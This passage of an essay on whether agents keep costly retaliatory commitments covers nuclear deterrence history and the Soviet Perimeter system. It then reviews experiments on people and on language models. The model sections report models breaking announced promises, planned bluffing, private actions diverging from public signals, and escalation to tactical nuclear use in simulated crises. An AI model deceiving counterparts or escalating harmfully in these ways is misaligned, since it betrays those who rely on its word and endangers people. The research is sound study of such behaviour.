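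Kissinger's two alternatives closely resemble the positions of Kavka, who thought a fully rational agent couldn't mean such a threat, and Lewis, who thought an agent who did mean it shouldn't carry it out. Kissinger also admitted that he had given the allies these assurances himself when he was in office. This is unusually direct evidence that officials can doubt their own government's declared commitments, though he was arguing for a change of policy that would give NATO nuclear forces it could use without inviting its own destruction.

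James Schlesinger had tried something similar as defence secretary earlier in the decade. He wanted the president to have choices other than all-out nuclear war in a crisis, but the European allies resisted, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Both men were looking for a response that would still be worth carrying out after deterrence had failed.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Former Soviet officers describe Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", as less automatic than the computer of popular accounts, which would destroy the United States by itself if the Soviet leadership died. The most important witness is Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system and later explained it to Western researchers, including the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote about it in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

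In this account, leaders who feared an attack could activate the system and give advance permission to launch. The system then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the military command. If it found both, the decision passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders by radio to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers but did not build it.

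The rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter. The Soviet Union tested them in the early 1980s, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that the system was still on duty. The evidence for the officers' role comes from the recollections of a few insiders, and outsiders don't know how the system works today. There is no good public evidence that it has ever been able to launch missiles without a human decision.

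Perimeter was also a strange deterrent because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Yarynich thought that one of its purposes was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning was true. That would make a mistaken launch less likely, which is valuable even if the officers would never have fired.

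### Proposals for automatic retaliation

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed going further. They argued that faster missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen beforehand. They repeated the case in 2024. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019, strongly supported military AI except in nuclear command.

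Official policy has so far favored human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. These promises rule out Kahn's machine, but they allow both the British letters and Perimeter as Yarynich described it. They leave a person able to reconsider retaliating, but don't determine what that person would do.

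### Locks, obedience and uncertainty

Neither Britain nor the Soviet Union seems to have bound itself to retaliate. Each arranged for someone else to make the final decision if its leaders were dead. Like Schelling's negotiator whose messenger is out of reach, the prime minister can no longer change the letter, but the commander can still disobey it. Arms Control Wonk reports that naval figures have suggested a commander might use their own judgement even if the letter ordered them to fire.

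Navies choose commanders mainly for their discipline, unlike Schelling's extortionists, who hire sadists. An obedient officer can retaliate without wanting revenge or thinking that retaliation is useful, and may not regard the decision as theirs to make. A state can therefore keep a commitment in a way that a single agent can't, because one person adopts it to deter and another carries it out from obedience. This works only if the officer doesn't question the purpose of the order, and even a very disciplined officer would have time to do so during several days of silence from home.

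Deliberate uncertainty fits the British arrangement best. A 1964 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute argued that ambiguity about one's intentions might deter almost as well as "an iron-clad guarantee" and would be more prudent if deterrence failed. It also quotes President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, on what American forces would be able to do after a Soviet attack. Existential deterrence requires only that ability.

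Governments have good reasons to keep people involved in retaliation, such as the danger of false alarms and the wish to keep control of their own weapons. Even a government that fully intended to retaliate would have these reasons, so avoiding locks doesn't show that governments expect to change their minds about retaliating.

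## Experiments on whether people and AI models carry out costly threats

Economists can't test nuclear retaliation in a laboratory, but they have often studied whether people will pay to hurt somebody who has treated them badly. Much of this work uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each gets the agreed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. When two strangers play once, rejecting a low offer costs the responder money and can't earn them a reputation. Backward induction therefore implies that the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer can safely offer very little.

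### Why people reject unfair offers

Many people reject low offers even though they lose money by doing so. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the average responder rejected offers below about 33% of the money. With €10 to share, such a person would turn down €3 to stop the proposer from keeping €7.

Rejecting a low offer resembles carrying out a threat, because proposers who expect rejection have a reason to offer more. But responders usually haven't made a threat or adopted a policy of rejecting low offers to influence the proposer. They may just be angry, or think nobody should put up with such treatment.

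*Social preferences or moral concerns* compares two explanations: that people care about their payoff relative to other people's, and that they ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Estimates of how much individuals cared about these things implied that, on average, they would reject only offers below about 3% of the money, or 1% without the moral reasoning. The estimates may be too low if they come from choices in which people were less likely to reject. But other motives, such as anger at a particular proposer, could also help explain why people reject larger offers than the estimates predict.

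*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) summarises experiments in which people who were sad or disgusted for reasons unrelated to the offer rejected unfair offers more often. A responder following a settled policy of rejecting unfair offers would have no reason to apply it more strictly when sad.

In the ultimatum game, experimenters can show responders an offer and wait for an answer, or ask them beforehand for the smallest offer they would accept and apply that answer automatically. The second method can't show whether people would stand by their answer, because they have no chance to revise it. If people planned to reject low offers but accepted them on the spot, they would be dropping their plan at the same point as a defender that reconsiders after an attack. If they rejected more offers on the spot than they had planned to, anger would be a likelier explanation than their plan.

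### What a delay changes

A delay gives responders a chance to reconsider. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered immediately, but between 60% and 80% when they had to wait about ten minutes.

This large effect suggests that people give up much costly retaliation after even a short wait. But waiting gives people time to calm down as well as to think. If their anger just faded, the result is weak evidence about a defender that was never angry and adopted its commitment by calculation.

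Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a 24-hour delay in a large internet experiment, with less consistent results. Some participants divided cash, while others divided lottery tickets for several large prizes, to imitate high stakes. The lottery group initially rejected fewer unfair offers than the cash group, and the delay reduced its rejections further. The cash group continued to reject more after the delay.

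Anger should have faded at least as much in a day as in ten minutes, so the people who still rejected cash offers may have been acting on principle. Upholding a principle by refusing a small sum costs little, but a defender in the hard case has much more at stake. The lottery group is therefore the better comparison, and there the delay did weaken retaliation. The difference between the two groups was greatest among people with lower cognitive ability, but this doesn't show that more able people were more willing to reconsider.

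### Promises and threats

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, came closer to the hard case by studying people who could make threats. They used the hold-up problem, in which one person pays for an investment and then bargains with a partner over the proceeds. Once the investor has spent the money, the partner can offer less than the investment cost, and the investor may still do best to accept. An investor who foresees this may not invest. The investor can threaten to reject a poor offer, or the partner can promise a good one.

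Threats and promises both made the problem less severe. Investors relied on their own threats as much as on their partners' promises, although the promises were more credible. The greater credibility of promises fits Gauthier's later view that rational agents have reason to keep most useful promises but not most failed threats. The investors' equal reliance on both suggests that people may trust their own threats too much.

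To explain the results, Ellingsen and Johannesson proposed that people care about fairness and about being consistent with what they have said. In their model, caring about fairness makes a promise to behave fairly more credible but a threat to punish unfairness less credible.

An example shows how the second effect could arise. Suppose you invest 60 to produce 100, and threaten to reject any share that doesn't cover your costs. Your partner offers you 55. If you accept, you lose 5 and your partner gains 45, leaving you 50 behind. If you reject, you lose 60 and your partner gets nothing, leaving you 60 behind. Someone who hates being worse off than their partner now has a further reason to accept.

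In the two-move game, the same dislike of being behind is instead a reason to retaliate, because the defender ends up 60 behind the attacker if it does nothing but only 20 behind if it retaliates. So the finding that fairness weakens threats may not apply to deterrence, where retaliation often hurts the attacker more than the defender.

People might carry out a threat in either game because they want to be consistent. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested whether people keep promises only because a promise raises the other person's expectations. Expectations couldn't account for the effect of promises, and Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their word for its own sake. People who feel the same about threats may carry them out too, but they are not in the hard case, because they value consistency for its own sake.

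### Reasoning and punishment in language models

Researchers can more easily control how much a language model reasons before acting than how much a person does. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first varied GPT-4o's reasoning in a public goods game. Each player can keep some money or put it into a pot that is doubled and shared equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% after fifteen steps of reasoning. Asking it to reassess its first answer cut contributions by 58%.

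They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In two of the games, a model could pay to punish someone who had failed to cooperate with it or with another player. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred in 100 runs, with the ordinary model's figure first.

| Models | Contributes to the pot | Punishes on its own behalf | Punishes on another's behalf |
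|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96, then 20 | 13, then 4 | 98, then 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100, then 2 | 100, then 74 | 100, then 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23, then 0 | 90, then 79 | 95, then 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99, then 93 | Fell | Rose |

Of these, punishing on one's own behalf is the closest to retaliation, and in all four model families the reasoning version did it less than the non-reasoning version. Results in the other punishment games were mixed. In the ultimatum game, for example, the minimum share o1 would accept was slightly lower than GPT-4o's (7% against 10%), but DeepSeek R1's minimum was about 22%, compared with 10% for V3.

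These results fit the prediction that agents who think more will retaliate less, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A reasoning model can differ from an ordinary one in its training as well as in how long it thinks. The experiments that varied reasoning within GPT-4o avoided this problem, but they measured cooperation, not punishment. None of the models had threatened anyone, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

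*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports partly opposite results. Groups of seven AI agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Agents could join an institution where they could spend one token either to punish another member, who then lost three tokens, or to reward another member, who then gained one. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people punished 1.66 times as much as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.00. But o3-mini's ratio rose with the amount of reasoning, from 0.22 at the lowest setting to 0.71 and then 0.88.

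The ratio could have risen because o3-mini gave fewer rewards. Punishment can also be useful when more rounds remain, since it may persuade others to contribute. An agent that reasons more might therefore punish more in a repeated game and less after a final encounter, since each could serve its interests.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), model agents that could punish one another contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less in the last round than those that couldn't, whereas people contributed about twelve tokens more. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12), so the agents don't seem to have been retaliating.

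### Whether models keep their word

Other experiments test whether models do what they publicly said they would do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that they had announced a certain move in a one-shot game. Each model saw what the other players had announced and then chose its real move in private. The models broke 56.6% of these promises on average, ranging from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most models, the reasoning behind a broken promise usually showed little sign that the model recognised it was breaking one.

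The models hadn't chosen these promises, though, and their instructions told them to maximise their payout. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks a promise assigned to it would probably break its own too. But an agent could reasonably feel more bound by a promise it had made itself.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment in which groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move, saw the others' announcements and then chose what to do. Whether a model does what it announced seems to depend heavily on the game. When all five agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% in another. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15% to 97%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10% to 99%.

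The private plans help to separate announcements that agents never meant to keep from those they abandoned later. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had planned more than 90% of the breaks. They were bluffing, so they had no commitment to reconsider. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player accepts a small one, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks. In about 28% of all cases, it announced the move it had planned and then did something else.

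That is closer to a defender that sincerely adopts a commitment and then drops it. But GPT-5.2 had also learned what the other players were announcing, so it may have been responding to new information. A private plan is also text that the model generated, and it may not reveal how the model reached its decision.

A model may also fail to carry out a threat because it has forgotten the threat or lacks the means, not because it has reconsidered. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that make promises that depend on abilities they don't have. It also mentions two other 2026 tests, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, of whether an agent later acts on an intention.

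### Simulated nuclear crises

Players in these games announced their own moves, not how they would punish someone else. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied threats directly by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Payne scored the possible actions on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, and counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

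| Model | Did about what it had signalled | Did more | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

The last column includes the cases where a model backed down from a threat, but also turns on which the signal wasn't a threat to retaliate. Payne separately counted 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them.

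Payne treated the other 208 as failures, which probably overstates how often deterrence failed. A deterrent threat is meant to stop the other side from doing something new, so an opponent that carries on as before may have been deterred. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and, by Payne's account, consistently failed to back them with strong enough action, while Claude made 34 and followed them up more closely. Opponents learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats.

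Carrying out a threat could also be useful in these crises. The side that escalated further gained territory, and each side could see how the other had behaved on earlier turns. Claude justified one large escalation by arguing that if it backed down, every rival in the world would see that pressure worked. Some scenarios encouraged this reasoning by including a warning to the leaders that backing down would invite further challenges. No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, but these incentives make that result hard to interpret.

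Some games had a fixed deadline, which made a reputation less valuable as the last turn approached. A model that retaliated only to protect its reputation should have become more restrained near the end. GPT-5.2 instead became much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. But the deadline was also its last chance to win back territory, so this escalation wasn't useless retaliation either.

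With only 21 games, chance could explain some of these differences. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a much larger set of nuclear questions, asking each question five times with the answers in random order. In escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. A single run in which a model retaliates is therefore poor evidence of a settled commitment.

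### Whether the models are imitating what they have read

Language models are trained on many texts about threats, including Cold War strategy and reports of ultimatum games. A model that retaliates in a simulation may be continuing a kind of story that is common in its training data. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models rejected unfair offers more often after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust, much as people do. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

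The wording of a threat may also affect a model more than the threatened consequences do. Oesterheld and colleagues, in their work on surrogate goals, wrote prompts telling models never to give in to silly or empty threats. One example was a protester who threatens to stop watering their own houseplants unless a company withdraws a product.

Payne considered the objection that the crises had prompted the models to act out the Cold War. For instance, Gemini often described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Payne answered that each model played both leaders, and that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. These differences show that the instructions didn't determine everything, but they don't rule out imitation, because different models could have learned different lessons from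 the same literature.

A threat based on imitation could still deter, but a model that is acting out a story about retaliation hasn't shown that its commitment survives reflection.

### An experiment that would test the question directly

A direct test needs defenders that adopt a commitment to deter attackers, see deterrence fail, and can then drop the commitment when their choice won't affect any later interaction. The main difficulty is that defenders have no reason to adopt a commitment that attackers know they can always drop. An experimenter could solve this by making the commitment binding only some of the time.

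Suppose strangers play the two-move game once, for money. The defender can switch on an instruction to retaliate, and the attacker sees whether it is on before deciding whether to attack. A coin toss then gives a 50% chance that the computer will launch an attack even if the attacker has chosen not to. If there is an attack, a second coin toss decides whether the instruction runs automatically or the defender may cancel it.

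An attacker that sees the instruction can expect to lose at least 15 by choosing to attack, so it should stay away. The defender can expect between −27.5 and −30 with the instruction on and −50 with it off, so it has good reason to switch the instruction on. About a quarter of the defenders that do so will then be attacked and be free to cancel it.

Some defenders will have meant to cancel all along, so the experimenter should ask for their private plans beforehand, as Shi and colleagues did with models. Nobody should be able to link a choice to the person who made it, and the players should never meet again, so that reputation doesn't affect the choice. Some defenders should choose at once and others after a day, and all of them should see both payoffs when they choose.

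A second group of defenders would face attacks without ever having the instruction. Any retaliation in this group must come from anger, principle or some other motive that doesn't depend on a commitment. If 30% of them retaliated and 50% of the committed defenders did, the commitment would seem to have made a difference. To detect this gap reliably, the experimenter would need about 90 free choices in each group, which would require about 370 defenders who had switched the instruction on. Committed defenders might suspect that the computer had caused the attack and be less angry, which would make a lasting commitment harder to detect.

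The experiment could also help distinguish Gauthier's 1984 view from a simple preference for consistency. After an attack, the experimenter could tell some defenders that a fault had hidden the instruction from the attacker, so it could never have deterred the attack. Under Gauthier's rule, these defenders may drop the commitment because it was never worth having, but someone who just dislikes going back on a decision would still want to keep it.

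An experimenter could let each AI model write its own standing instructions, show them to the opponent, and let the model edit them after an attack. The model would need a record of why it wrote them, so that it couldn't drop the commitment merely by forgetting it. An unfamiliar story that avoided the language of deterrence would make the model less likely to imitate familiar examples. The model would also need an aim, such as protecting a client's money, but ordering it to maximise its payoff at every step would come close to telling it to cancel the commitment.

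Each version would need many runs, because models answer inconsistently. The experimenter could then vary how long one model reasoned before deciding whether to cancel. If more reasoning made the model less likely to carry out its own threat, but didn't change how often it retaliated when it had made no threat, that would be good evidence that reflection was weakening the commitment itself and not just a general tendency to punish.
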